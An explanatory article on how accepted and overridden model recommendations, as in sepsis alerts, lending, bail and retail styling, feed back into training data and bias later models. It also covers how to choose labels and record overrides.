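# How recommendations that people follow, and those they override, become training data for later models

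## How a followed recommendation becomes a training example

Many organisations use statistical models to advise their staff on individual cases. A hospital's model flags a possible infection, or a bank's model scores a loan application, and a doctor or loan officer decides what to do. That person can follow the recommendation by taking the action it points to, or override it by rejecting or changing that action. Either way, the organisation stores the facts on file at the time, the action taken and the result, and often uses these records to train later versions of the model.

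The old model influenced many of the records used to train a new one, so the new model learns partly about patients or borrowers and partly about the effects of the old model's output. Engineers call this a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data used to train it or its successor. A record is contaminated, in this sense, if an earlier model's output influenced the action or the outcome in it. A contaminated record can be accurate, as when a patient did receive the antibiotics and did go home well, but it is hard to know what to infer from it.

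### One alert, from warning to retraining

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, is a good example because many US hospitals run automated alerts for it. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 and the second in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first. In the four health systems studied, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a high enough score triggers an alert.

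Suppose a patient on a surgical ward crosses the threshold and the doctor on duty sees the alert. She may follow it and order a blood culture, antibiotics and fluids, or she may decide that the patient's fast pulse comes from pain after the operation and dismiss the alert. The outcome is whether the patient's blood pressure and kidney function remain stable over the next hours or days.

A label is the value that a model is trained to predict or reproduce for a case. To get a label from an outcome, somebody has to write a rule that turns a patient's chart into a yes or a no. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, a consensus definition that requires evidence of both suspected infection and organ dysfunction at around the same time. Suspected infection means a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, the first given between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture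 order. Organ dysfunction means a change of two points or more on a standard organ-failure score.

Both parts of the definition depend on what the doctor did. Clinicians order the cultures and antibiotics, so a doctor who follows the alert supplies half of a positive label. If the patient's kidneys were failing because of dehydration, the case may now count as sepsis. If early antibiotics stop a real infection before any organ suffers, the case counts as no sepsis, although the alert was right. If the doctor overrides the alert and nobody orders a culture later, the patient cannot meet the definition, even if infected.

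The first version was tied even more closely to clinicians' behaviour. According to a critic quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers had built it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The standard definitions of sepsis also disagree with one another. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital encounters and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases.

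The last step is retraining, which means fitting a model again on newer cases, either from scratch or by adjusting the existing version. Hospitals retrain because models lose accuracy as patients, equipment and record-keeping change. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes practices ranging from occasional repairs, made when somebody notices a problem, to continuous updating, in which new cases are routinely used to update the model.

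At all four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, version 1 sent live alerts until version 2 replaced it. Before the switch, each site fine-tuned version 2 on data from its own past patients. If any of those data date from the period of live alerts, version 2 learned partly from how doctors responded to version 1. This feedback can occur only if clinicians see the scores. When Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, the system stored its scores without showing them to clinicians, so the scores could not affect treatment.

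### The outcome that nobody observes

When the alert fired, the patient could have been treated or not, and the hospital learns only the outcome of the option taken. The outcome under the other option, called the counterfactual outcome, never occurred, so better record-keeping cannot capture it. According to *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025), a doctor and patient would ideally know both the patient's risk with the treatment and the risk without it. The difference between the two is the effect of the treatment.

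In a hypothetical example, 100 patients on each of two wards trigger the alert, and all of them receive the same treatment. On ward A, 40 would have gone into shock without the treatment, which prevents 30 of those shocks. On ward B, only 10 would have gone into shock, and the treatment helps none of them. Both wards therefore have the same records of 100 alerts, 100 treatments, 10 shocks and 90 good outcomes. An analyst who has only these records cannot tell that the alert spared 30 people from shock on ward A but led to 100 useless courses of drugs on ward B.

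Overrides supply some untreated cases for comparison. But doctors don't override at random. They may well override when a patient looks healthier than the score suggests, in which case the untreated group was healthier to begin with. Adding the treatment to the model as an input does not solve this. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a New Zealand model of five-year cardiovascular risk. It was built on the records of more than 400,000 people and includes blood pressure medication among its inputs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes such medication, the model estimates a risk of 15%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%.

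She should not stop taking her tablets. The likely explanation is that people on the medication more often have a history of hypertension, which raises their risk but is not in the model. The 11% describes people who were not taking the drug, and she differs from them.

### Recommending an action and predicting a risk

What a new model learns from ward A's 90 good outcomes depends on what the system is for.

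The first case is a system that recommends an action, such as "start antibiotics". If the hospital records every followed recommendation with no bad result as a success, ward A yields 90 successes in 100, and the new model learns that antibiotics are the right advice for patients like these. But 60 of those 90 patients would have been fine without treatment, so the file would contain 60 successes even if the drugs had done nothing. The hospital is often counting a good outcome in favor of the advice when it shows only that the patient was not going to get worse.

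Suppose instead that the system predicts the risk of shock, and the label is whether shock occurred. It correctly gave these patients a 40% chance of shock if untreated. The records contain only 10 shocks per 100 patients, so the new model learns a risk of 10%, and the 30 shocks that treatment prevented count as false alarms. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe this problem using a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have overestimated the danger. They point out that the models used with the most successful treatments may have the lowest measured accuracy.

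Something similar can happen before any model is in use, because ordinary care also changes outcomes. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model meant to identify pneumonia patients at low enough risk to be treated at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because the hospitals in the training data had treated them intensively. Sending them home because of that estimate would have denied them that treatment.

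Risk predictions can also reinforce themselves. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient goes without ECMO and dies. After retraining, the model predicts 0% for such patients. The percentages are illustrative, but the same thing can happen whenever a rule denies an effective treatment to patients with poor scores.

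So the direction depends on whether the action that a score prompts makes the labelled event more or less likely. A prediction is self-fulfilling if it leads to actions that make it come true, and self-defeating if those actions stop it coming true. Balcarcel and colleagues use the terms "positive" and "negative" feedback loops, which are correct in systems theory but easy to misread because other writers use "negative" to mean harmful.

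### Loops through the training set and loops through the outcome

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give a more general account in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They treat a decision system as a chain. A person has measurable features *x* and will have an outcome *y*; the model predicts *y* from *x*; a decision *d* follows from the prediction; and after some delay the pair (*x*, *y*) can join the data for retraining. The decision can affect several links in this chain, giving five types of loop. In three of them, the decision changes who comes before the system, what those people are like, or which features the system observes. The other two directly concern retraining.

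In what Pagan and colleagues call the ML model feedback loop, the decision determines whether a pair enters the training data. A lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan, and an employer learns about job performance only from people it hired. Statisticians call such data selective labels. The loop does not exist if every pair enters the data regardless of the decision.

In an outcome feedback loop, the decision changes the outcome *y* before anyone records it. For example, a lender who charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate makes default more likely. The data set may then mislead even if no cases are missing. The process becomes a loop only when the altered outcome goes back into training or validation.

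The sepsis alert belongs mainly under this heading, since treatment changes the course of the illness. It is also partly a selection problem, because evidence of infection enters the chart only if somebody orders a culture. Loops often occur together, and Pagan and colleagues note that lending can involve all five. They also treat all five as forms of performative prediction, in which predictions change the outcomes they are meant to predict.

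Their simulations suggest why the distinction matters in practice. They modelled an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one more interested than the other in a particular item. The platform showed the item to users whose predicted interest exceeded 0.5 and retrained its model after each round.

To simulate the ML model loop, they let the platform record responses only from users who had seen the item. The model soon became accurate for the keen group. It stayed inaccurate for the other group for a long time, but that error eventually approached zero too, because random variation put a few of the group's members over the threshold. To simulate the outcome loop, they assumed that showing the item raised the probability of a click by 20% and withholding it lowered the probability by the same amount. The model started out unbiased, but its estimates of users' real interest settled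 at about 0.2 too high for the keen group and 0.2 too low for the other.

More data fixed the first problem but caused the second. In the outcome simulation, the retrained model predicted clicks well but was wrong about interest, which the platform could not observe, so a check against recorded clicks would have found little wrong. Pagan and colleagues chose the size of the effect, so the figures don't show how large the error would be in a hospital or a bank. The first result is also less reassuring than it seems, because recovery depended on a few users crossing the threshold by chance, which might take a very long time in a system with a strict cut-off and little noise.

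### Origins of the concern

Software engineers came to the problem through maintenance costs. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied to machine learning the idea of "technical debt", Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that quick coding creates later. They classed feedback loops as a form of "analysis debt" because developers struggle to predict a model's behaviour before release if the live model will influence its own future training data. These loops, they warned, are harder to detect when they act gradually, which may happen when a team seldom updates its model. They distinguished direct loops from hidden ones, in which two systems affect each other through the world, and suggested randomising some decisions or shielding part of the data from the model's influence as partial remedies.

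In medicine, van Geloven and colleagues trace back to 1987 the idea that "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action". Lenert, Matheny and Walsh gave the problem its name in a 2019 paper, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. They argued that the better a model and its accompanying treatments work, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting it may not be the best response. They proposed modelling the treatments along with the outcome. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied the same year in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, agreeing about the problem but arguing that the proposed solution was insufficient. They wrote that an alert should estimate the "treatment-naïve" risk, meaning the risk if nobody intervenes, and that this requires explicit causal methods. Without them,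 they argued, a model will class high-risk patients as low-risk because doctors treated similar patients in the past, and updating a successful model makes the error worse.

Later work connected this medical concern with the engineers' worry about hidden loops. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a study, conducted with the Icahn School of Medicine, of what happens after a hospital starts using a model to guide care. The researchers found that deploying a model could harm the later performance of both that model and others.

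## Deciding what counts as a successful outcome

Before an organisation can train a new model on old decisions, somebody has to decide which of them succeeded. There are four obvious rules. A decision can count as a success if the person followed the recommendation, if nobody complained or appealed, if the records show no bad event, or if somebody measured the result and it was good. The first rule costs almost no money to apply and gives an answer within seconds. The last may take years to apply, so organisations have an incentive to use one of the others.

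### What each label proves

A log of followed recommendations proves that people took the recommended action, but not that they read the recommendation, since they might have done the same thing anyway. In 2017, Agarwal and Langford, two researchers at Microsoft, gave the example of a phone app that recommends exercises and judges each recommendation by whether the user followed it. If a user goes for the suggested run, that doesn't show that running was the best advice, and the app collects no data on whether other advice would have worked better. Agarwal and Langford wanted to keep the signal, but they treated it as information about only the action taken. Using it as a success label would count every followed recommendation as right by definition and every override as wrong.

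A lack of complaints is also weak evidence of success, because people complain only if they notice that something went wrong, blame the decision for it and think a complaint worth the trouble. The 90 patients on the hypothetical ward B who did well after useless drugs had no obvious reason to complain. Brad Klingenberg, then chief algorithms officer of the clothing company Stitch Fix, said in the SuperDataScience podcast *Human-in-the-Loop Algorithms in Retail* (2020) that when a shopper leaves an ill-fitting garment in the dressing room, the shop almost certainly learns nothing about the shopper or the garment. His colleague Jeff Cooper told the consulting firm BCG that people who return clothes to a big retailer don't necessarily explain why, whereas Stitch Fix's clients do because it helps their stylist.

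When the records show no bad event, there may have been none, or it may have happened later or at another hospital, or gone undetected because nobody ran the right test, as when a patient with sepsis never has a culture. Whether an outcome counts as bad also depends on how the event is defined. One lender in Spain classed a loan as bad only after at least three consecutive months of delinquency, so a borrower two months behind still counted as good. Treating the absence of a bad event as a success is most misleading when the recommended action makes the event impossible. A rejected applicant cannot default on a loan she never received, so every followed recommendation to reject would be recorded as a success.

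A good measured result shows that the case went well after the action taken, as long as every case is measured the same way whatever the person decided. It doesn't show that the action caused the result, since wards A and B had the same 90 good outcomes. The measurement may also be a stand-in for something else. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations from the STANDING Together project, gives the example of using the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needs. That estimate will be too low for patients who need treatment but can't get it, because little is spent on them.

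### Imitating successes and estimating success rates

Suppose a system recommends action A in 1,000 similar cases. People follow it in 900 and choose action B in the other 100. Both actions succeed 80% of the time, so the records hold 720 successes for A and 80 for B. A developer who wants the next model to learn from good decisions might discard the 200 failures and train it to reproduce the action taken in the remaining 800 cases. That model will pick A 90% of the time, because 720 is 90% of 800. It picks A more often because people usually followed the old system, even though A works no better than B.

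Now suppose B succeeds 85% of the time. The records then hold 85 successes for B and 720 for A, so A's share is 89%. B is the better action, but its share has grown by only about half a percentage point. If the new model always outputs the most common action, instead of choosing actions in proportion to their shares, it will recommend A in every case.

In general, if people follow the recommendation with probability *f*, and the actions succeed at rates *p*(A) and *p*(B), then

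A's share of the successes = *f* × *p*(A) / [*f* × *p*(A) + (1 − *f*) × *p*(B)].

When *f* is 0.9, B has to succeed nine times as often as A to supply half of the successes. Because B can't succeed more than 100% of the time, this is possible only if A succeeds in about 11% of cases or fewer. Here, discarding the failures as quality control removes 180 A cases and 15 B cases and leaves the mixture almost unchanged.

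The alternative is to keep the failures and estimate how often each action succeeded when people took it. That gives 720 out of 900 for A, or 80%, and 85 out of 100 for B, or 85%. A system that recommends the action with the higher estimate would switch to B. With this method, the number of times people chose A affects only the precision of A's estimate.

With only 100 B cases, though, the standard error of the difference is nearly four percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a five-point gap. The organisation would need about 4,600 cases, including 460 overrides, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. And if people chose B for the cases it suited best, B's 85% success rate is a poor guide to how B would have done in the other 900.

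The choice of label also affects the estimates. The table below applies all four labels to the same 1,000 cases, with true success rates of 80% for A and 85% for B. In this hypothetical example, one bad result in five leads to a complaint. The organisation reviews every override and so records all of B's bad results, but it records only half of A's.

| Label | A cases counted as successes | B cases counted as successes | A's share of all successes |
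|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation followed | 900 of 900 (100%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100% |
| Nobody complained | 864 of 900 (96%) | 97 of 100 (97%) | 89.9% |
| No bad event recorded | 810 of 900 (90%) | 85 of 100 (85%) | 90.5% |
| Measured result good | 720 of 900 (80%) | 85 of 100 (85%) | 89.4% |

Counting complaints shrinks B's advantage from five points to one. Counting recorded events reverses it, because the organisation checked more closely for problems when staff overrode the advice. These assumptions are invented, but an organisation that audits overrides but not acceptances will create the same kind of bias. The last column hardly changes after the first row, so better measurement does very little for a model that imitates successes.

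### Loans, bail and selective labels

If people had followed the advice in all 1,000 cases, the records would contain no results for B and nobody could estimate its success rate. Lenders face this problem, called selective labels, with every applicant they reject.

Lakkaraju and colleagues described the general problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him before trial. The released defendants are not a random sample, and the judge may have chosen them partly for unrecorded reasons. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) when they compared an algorithm's bail decisions with those of judges. They also noted that a judge may care about more than the outcome an algorithm predicts, so a decision that looks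 like a mistake by that measure may not be one.

Both groups used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues called their method contraction. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 while a strict one releases 80. The analyst starts with the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, whose behaviour after release is known, and removes the 10 whom the algorithm rates riskiest. The analyst can then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the strict judge's 80, without guessing what any detained defendant would have done.

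Contraction can test only an algorithm that releases fewer people than the most lenient judge. It also requires judges to have different release rates, and their rates wouldn't differ if they all followed the same recommendation. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses similar differences to train models as well as to evaluate them. It also describes earlier work that filled in a bad outcome for cases that several decision-makers consistently rejected. This is reasonable if they judged independently, but people who all saw the same risk score may have agreed because of the score.

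One lending experiment gives an unusually direct measure of the gap between approved applicants and everyone else. Monedo, a financial technology company, approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random, including some that it would normally have rejected. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares these with 39,579 loans approved in the usual way. Of the ordinary loans, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of the random ones. The company's scoring was evidently useful, but a new model trained on the ordinary loans would learn from borrowers much safer than the applicants it had to judge.

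Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applications. If the 39% figure held for accepted applicants in general, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted, and the other 16% to 27% would have repaid. A label of "no bad event recorded" would count all of the rejections as successes, including those of applicants who would have repaid.

Testing a model only on approved loans can also misjudge how many loans will go bad. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test predicted that 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad, but the figure among new applicants was about 21%. On real data from Monedo, the error was much smaller, typically 3.6 percentage points, but still costly for a lender. Kozodoi and colleagues concluded that better evaluation helped more than reject inference, the practice of estimating outcomes for rejected applicants.

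Their simulated lender also retrained its model repeatedly, across 500 batches of applications. The model improved as approved loans accumulated, but the loans it chose still had a bad rate averaging about six points higher than those chosen by a model trained on every applicant's outcome. This result is less encouraging than that of the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, in which enough of the missing group eventually entered the data by chance.

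If a lender always follows its scorecard, the attributes on file fully explain which outcomes are missing. Once staff override the scorecard to reject people because of information it doesn't use, such as a court judgment, no adjustment based on the file alone can fully correct for the missing outcomes. But when staff approve an applicant the scorecard would have rejected, the lender sees an outcome it would otherwise have missed.

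In theory, retraining on accepted cases can make a model as wrong as its parameters allow. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with an example in which every applicant would repay. The applicants are of two types, and the lender approves only the smaller one, which makes up a tenth of the population. The model has a single parameter, which moves the two types' scores in opposite directions. Because the approved applicants all repay, retraining raises their type's scores and lowers the other type's as far as the parameter allows. The best value for the whole population is zero, which treats the two types alike. The example is artificial, since such a simple model cannot represent the fact that everyone repays, but it shows that a lender who retrains this way has no general guarantee against such errors.

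A labelling error can make a wrong rejection permanent. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) describes a group in which 70 of 100 applicants would repay, but the records wrongly show 40% of those repayments as failures. Only 42 appear to be good borrowers, so a model that approves applicants whose chance of repaying looks higher than 50% rejects the whole group. The group then produces no new labels, and the error remains. In another simulation in the paper, the initial data left out part of the population, and the model kept rejecting a group that made up 15% of applicants through every round of retraining. Developers would usually check the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, but the AUC on the collected data gave no sign of the problem.

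Courts and banks are the best-studied cases, but *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists others, including diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring, financial audits, wildlife conservation and content moderation.

### What stylists select and what clients keep

At Stitch Fix, two people respond to each recommendation, and the company records both responses. By the company's account, its software ranks the stock for each client, a human stylist makes the final choice, and the client keeps what she likes and returns the rest. In an interview by Rajpurohit (2015), *Brad Klingenberg, StitchFix on Building Analytics-powered Personal Stylist*, Klingenberg explained that the software makes its recommendations to stylists, not clients. This gives the company additional feedback, because a stylist can decline a recommended item.

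A developer can train two models on these data. One estimates the chance that a stylist will select a recommended item, so its label is whether the stylist followed the recommendation. The other estimates the chance that a client will keep an item that a stylist sent. Its label is a measured result, but it exists only for items that stylists chose.

The selection model and the keep model can rank the same items in opposite orders. Suppose the software recommends a grey cardigan for 1,000 clients and an orange jumpsuit for another 1,000. Stylists send the cardigan to 400 clients, of whom 120 keep it, and the jumpsuit to 50, of whom 35 keep it. The selection model scores the cardigan higher, at 40% to 5%, and the keep model scores the jumpsuit higher, at 70% to 30%.

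Neither ranking is enough to decide what to recommend next. The 280 returned cardigans are good evidence that stylists send the cardigan too often. The jumpsuit is harder to judge because its 70% keep rate comes from 50 clients whom the stylists expected to like it. It may be that almost none of the other 950 would have kept it, or that the stylists were too cautious. The company would have to send more jumpsuits to find out.

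In Klingenberg's example, stylists rightly never send heavy winter clothes to clients in hot places during the summer, so a model trained on what clients keep has no data about that combination. It may extrapolate from colder places, where people keep their coats, and rank a parka highly for someone in Phoenix in July. A model trained to predict stylists' selections would not make that mistake. Klingenberg concluded that the company had to consider what stylists chose not to send as well as what they sent.

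Stylists could also see information that the software could not use. *Machine and Expert-Human Resources* (Colson, 2014) mentioned clients' Pinterest boards and free-text requests, such as a note asking for clothes for a cruise. A stylist who rejected a recommended wool suit after reading that note was rejecting it for the cruise, not for clients in general. The company's website now describes software that scores items against these notes and searches for stock that resembles the clothes in clients' pictures. A refusal today is probably less likely to reflect a note that only the stylist could read, so pooling old and new refusals could be a mistake. The company has kept its stylists, and an executive defended their role at a trade conference in 2026, according to ClickZ's *Why Stitch Fix Is Doubling Down on Human Stylists*.

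Even keeping an item is not quite the same as liking it. According to Klingenberg in 2020, a Stitch Fix client paid a $20 styling fee, which the company credited towards anything she kept, and she received a discount if she kept all five items. A client who loved four of them might well have kept the fifth for the discount. Stitch Fix also asked clients directly about size and style, which gave it a way to check whether they liked what they kept.

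### Choosing a label

A good label describes what happened in the case, and someone who didn't know the system's recommendation should be able to assign it. "The borrower repaid within two years" passes this test, but "the officer agreed with the score" does not. The organisation should look for bad results equally hard, and for equally long, whether or not people followed the advice. If it can follow up only some cases, it should choose them at random from both groups rather than concentrate on overrides.

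Cases without an outcome need a separate category. A rejected loan application doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid, and an untested patient is not a confirmed negative. Counting such cases as successes or failures will make the old model's decisions look better or worse than the evidence supports.

The label should also reflect the downsides of treatment. If "success" means only that a patient avoided shock, a hospital will never find a reason in the data to give fewer antibiotics, so it should record side effects and the length of treatment as well. These goals sometimes conflict, and it is usually better to record each outcome separately than to merge them into a combined label from which the individual outcomes can't be recovered.

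Deciding when to measure the outcome is harder. A two-year repayment label is more informative than a three-month one, but a lender that waits for it will be training on old loans. A reasonable compromise is to use the three-month label and check how often it disagrees with the two-year label for each recommended action, using loans old enough to have both. An early label that overstates how well the recommended action works will mislead the next model, even if the label is accurate on average.

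Whoever chooses the label should write down the reasons. The STANDING Together recommendations include describing who decided on each label and how they generated it, with a warning where it depends on individual discretion or a proxy. But documentation alone won't reveal an error. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests comparing the label with other outcomes, or having experts examine a subset of the records in more detail. If people usually follow a system's advice, that subset should include plenty of uneventful cases in which someone accepted the recommendation, because nobody would otherwise have a reason to reopen them.

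## Recording and interpreting acceptances and overrides

An organisation can re-examine cases where someone followed a recommendation and nothing notable happened only if it can find them. It therefore has to store the advice and the person's response, as well as the action and the outcome.

### What a usable record contains

The table uses the earlier example of the surgical patient with the sepsis alert, but here the doctor follows only part of the advice. She orders a blood culture and fluids but withholds the antibiotics.

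| Field | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The case as it looked at the time | Vital signs and test results as of 2 pm | Later results and corrections slip into the training data |
| Model version | Version 1, with this hospital's alert threshold | Analysts mix up responses to different models |
| Recommendation | Score of 71; treat for possible sepsis | Nobody can tell acceptances from overrides |
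| Whether and when the person saw it | Displayed at 2.02 pm | Analysts credit or blame the model for decisions it did not influence |
| Response | Modified | Partial agreement counts as rejection |
| Action | Culture and fluids, no antibiotics | Nobody knows which treatment the outcome followed |
| Reason | Fast pulse probably due to pain | Analysts cannot tell a bad recommendation from a busy doctor |
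| Person | Staff code, role and experience | One doctor's habits look like facts about patients |
| Later outcome | Blood pressure and kidney function stable after three days | There is no result to learn from |

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for systems that advise clinicians on chronic illness. It holds the patient's state, the recommendation, the response (accept, modify or reject), the action, the clinician, the payment contract and the later outcome. Singh and colleagues include the contract because a clinic that earns money from each visit has a reason to refer patients to specialists, whatever the system recommends. They call this the minimal structure for a system that learns, but it has no field for the model version, whether the clinician saw the recommendation, or the reason for the response. Without the first two, nobody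 can separate the effects of successive models or exclude periods when a model ran without showing clinicians its recommendations.

If a record contains only the action and the outcome, developers cannot tell whether the doctor followed the model, acted independently or overrode it, although they would want to use these cases differently. For example, a record might show that a patient received antibiotics and went home well. The doctor may have followed the model's alert, in which case the model influenced the record. She may have ordered the drugs before the alert appeared, so that the model had no influence. Or the model may have given the patient a low score and she treated him anyway, which would make the case an override and possibly evidence of an infection that the model missed.

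If a model's advice wasn't recorded, running the old model again on the stored data doesn't always recover it. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool that scores each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. A software fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so staff saw wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could study these errors because the scores that staff saw were on file. Nobody could reproduce the fault afterwards, and rerunning the model gave the score that a screener should have seen, which was sometimes far from the one she saw. The facts of a case can also change, as when investigators identify a different adult as the suspected perpetrator, so even a model without faults can give a different score later.

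When records include all the fields, analysts can also estimate the follow probability, which is the chance that people follow a recommendation in a given kind of case. Some methods of correcting old records use this probability as a weight.

### Overrides in difficult cases

A complete record can still be misleading if people override mainly in one kind of case. Suppose a system recommends action A in 1,000 cases, of which 900 are routine and 100 are difficult. People follow the advice in the routine cases, and A succeeds in 810 of them, or 90%. In the difficult cases they choose action B, which succeeds in 60 of the 100, whereas A would have succeeded in only 40.

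The overrides produced 20 extra successes, for a total of 870 instead of 850, even though they succeeded only 60% of the time and the followed recommendations succeeded 90% of the time. A new model that doesn't know which cases were difficult will estimate a 90% success rate for A and 60% for B, and will recommend A every time. If that persuades people to stop overriding, the organisation loses 20 successes per 1,000 cases.

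Recording the difficulty of each case removes the unfair comparison, but the records still hold no outcomes for A in the difficult cases, so they can't show whether B was the better choice there. Some variation in people's behaviour would help. If they had followed the advice in 10 of the difficult cases, chosen at random, the organisation might have seen 4 successes in 10 for A and 54 in 90 for B. B correctly comes out ahead by 20 percentage points, but the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

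Real overrides can be just as concentrated. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain common painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before (845 of 1,412), compared with 4% for everyone else (37 of 949). The override rate ranged from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology. The bias here would probably be in the opposite direction from the example, because people who have already taken a drug without obvious trouble are likely to be safer cases.

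### What an override can mean

The best-studied overrides are of drug alerts, which warn doctors about interactions, allergies and doses when they prescribe electronically. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also checked a sample of the overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines, and considered between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. For alerts about drug interactions, the range was 0% to 95%.

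Because the range is so wide, an override alone is almost no guide to whether the doctor or the alert was wrong. The lowest overall approval rate comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of those alerts, and reviewers approved of 85 of the 289 overrides they examined. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers approved of 338 out of 496 overrides of interaction alerts, or 68.2%, although the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. A developer who treated all these overrides as corrections would teach the next model to drop many sound warnings about kidneys, but ignoring them all would preserve many useless interaction alerts.

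Doctors who override an alert often still intend to follow part of its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, where doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reason, given for 33% of the overrides, was "Will Monitor as Recommended", and doctors gave "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" for another 27.1%. About 60% of the overrides were therefore partial acceptances, at least in intention. A system with a separate "modify" response would have recorded outright rejection of at most 37% of the alerts. The action field is needed to check whether the doctors then did the monitoring.

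Busy people often leave the reason field blank. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Doctors overrode 95% of them and gave no reason in 37.7% of cases. Singh and colleagues think even ten seconds of form-filling per recommendation is too much in a clinic that handles dozens an hour, and they recommend one or two clicks instead.

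They divide overrides into five types according to what the developer should do about them:

- In a context override, the clinician knows something that the system doesn't, for example that the patient has stopped taking her tablets. The developer should add that kind of information to the model's inputs.
- In a judgement override, both have the same information and the clinician disagrees. This is direct evidence about the quality of the recommendation.
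- In a workflow override, the clinician agrees but has no time or staff to act that day. The developer should leave the case out of the preference data.
- In a protocol override, a rule of the institution takes precedence, such as a requirement that a cardiologist approve the drug. The model needs to know about the rule.
- In a capability override, the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice. The remedy is support or training for the clinician.

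Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so someone has to infer the type from the alternative they chose, their past behaviour, their colleagues' responses and any stated reason. The inference will often be uncertain. For example, a nurse who refers a patient to a cardiologist may be following a clinic rule or avoiding an unfamiliar drug, and the referral looks the same either way. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest assigning each override a probability of belonging to each type.

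### Weighting responses by the clinician's capability

Singh and colleagues are most concerned about capability overrides because these can make a system stop giving good advice. Their example is the SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that guidelines recommend for certain patients with heart failure. Suppose 35 out of 50 primary care doctors override the recommendation to start it because they have little experience with the drug, and refer the patient to a cardiologist. A model that counts all responses equally will rate the recommendation as poor and stop making it. Singh and colleagues call this loss of correct but difficult-to-follow recommendations suppression bias.

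Their remedy adapts the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to infer the value of options from people's choices between them. If the recommendation *r* has value *R*(*r*) and the clinician's alternative *a* has value *R*(*a*), then

probability of preferring *a* to *r* = σ(β × [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*r*)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The larger β is, the more reliably the clinician picks the better option. If the alternative is better by one unit, a clinician with a β of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time and one with a β of 2 chooses it 88% of the time. Singh and colleagues set β = β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is the clinician's capability in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. They use the same quantity to weight each response in training, so capable clinicians' choices count for more.

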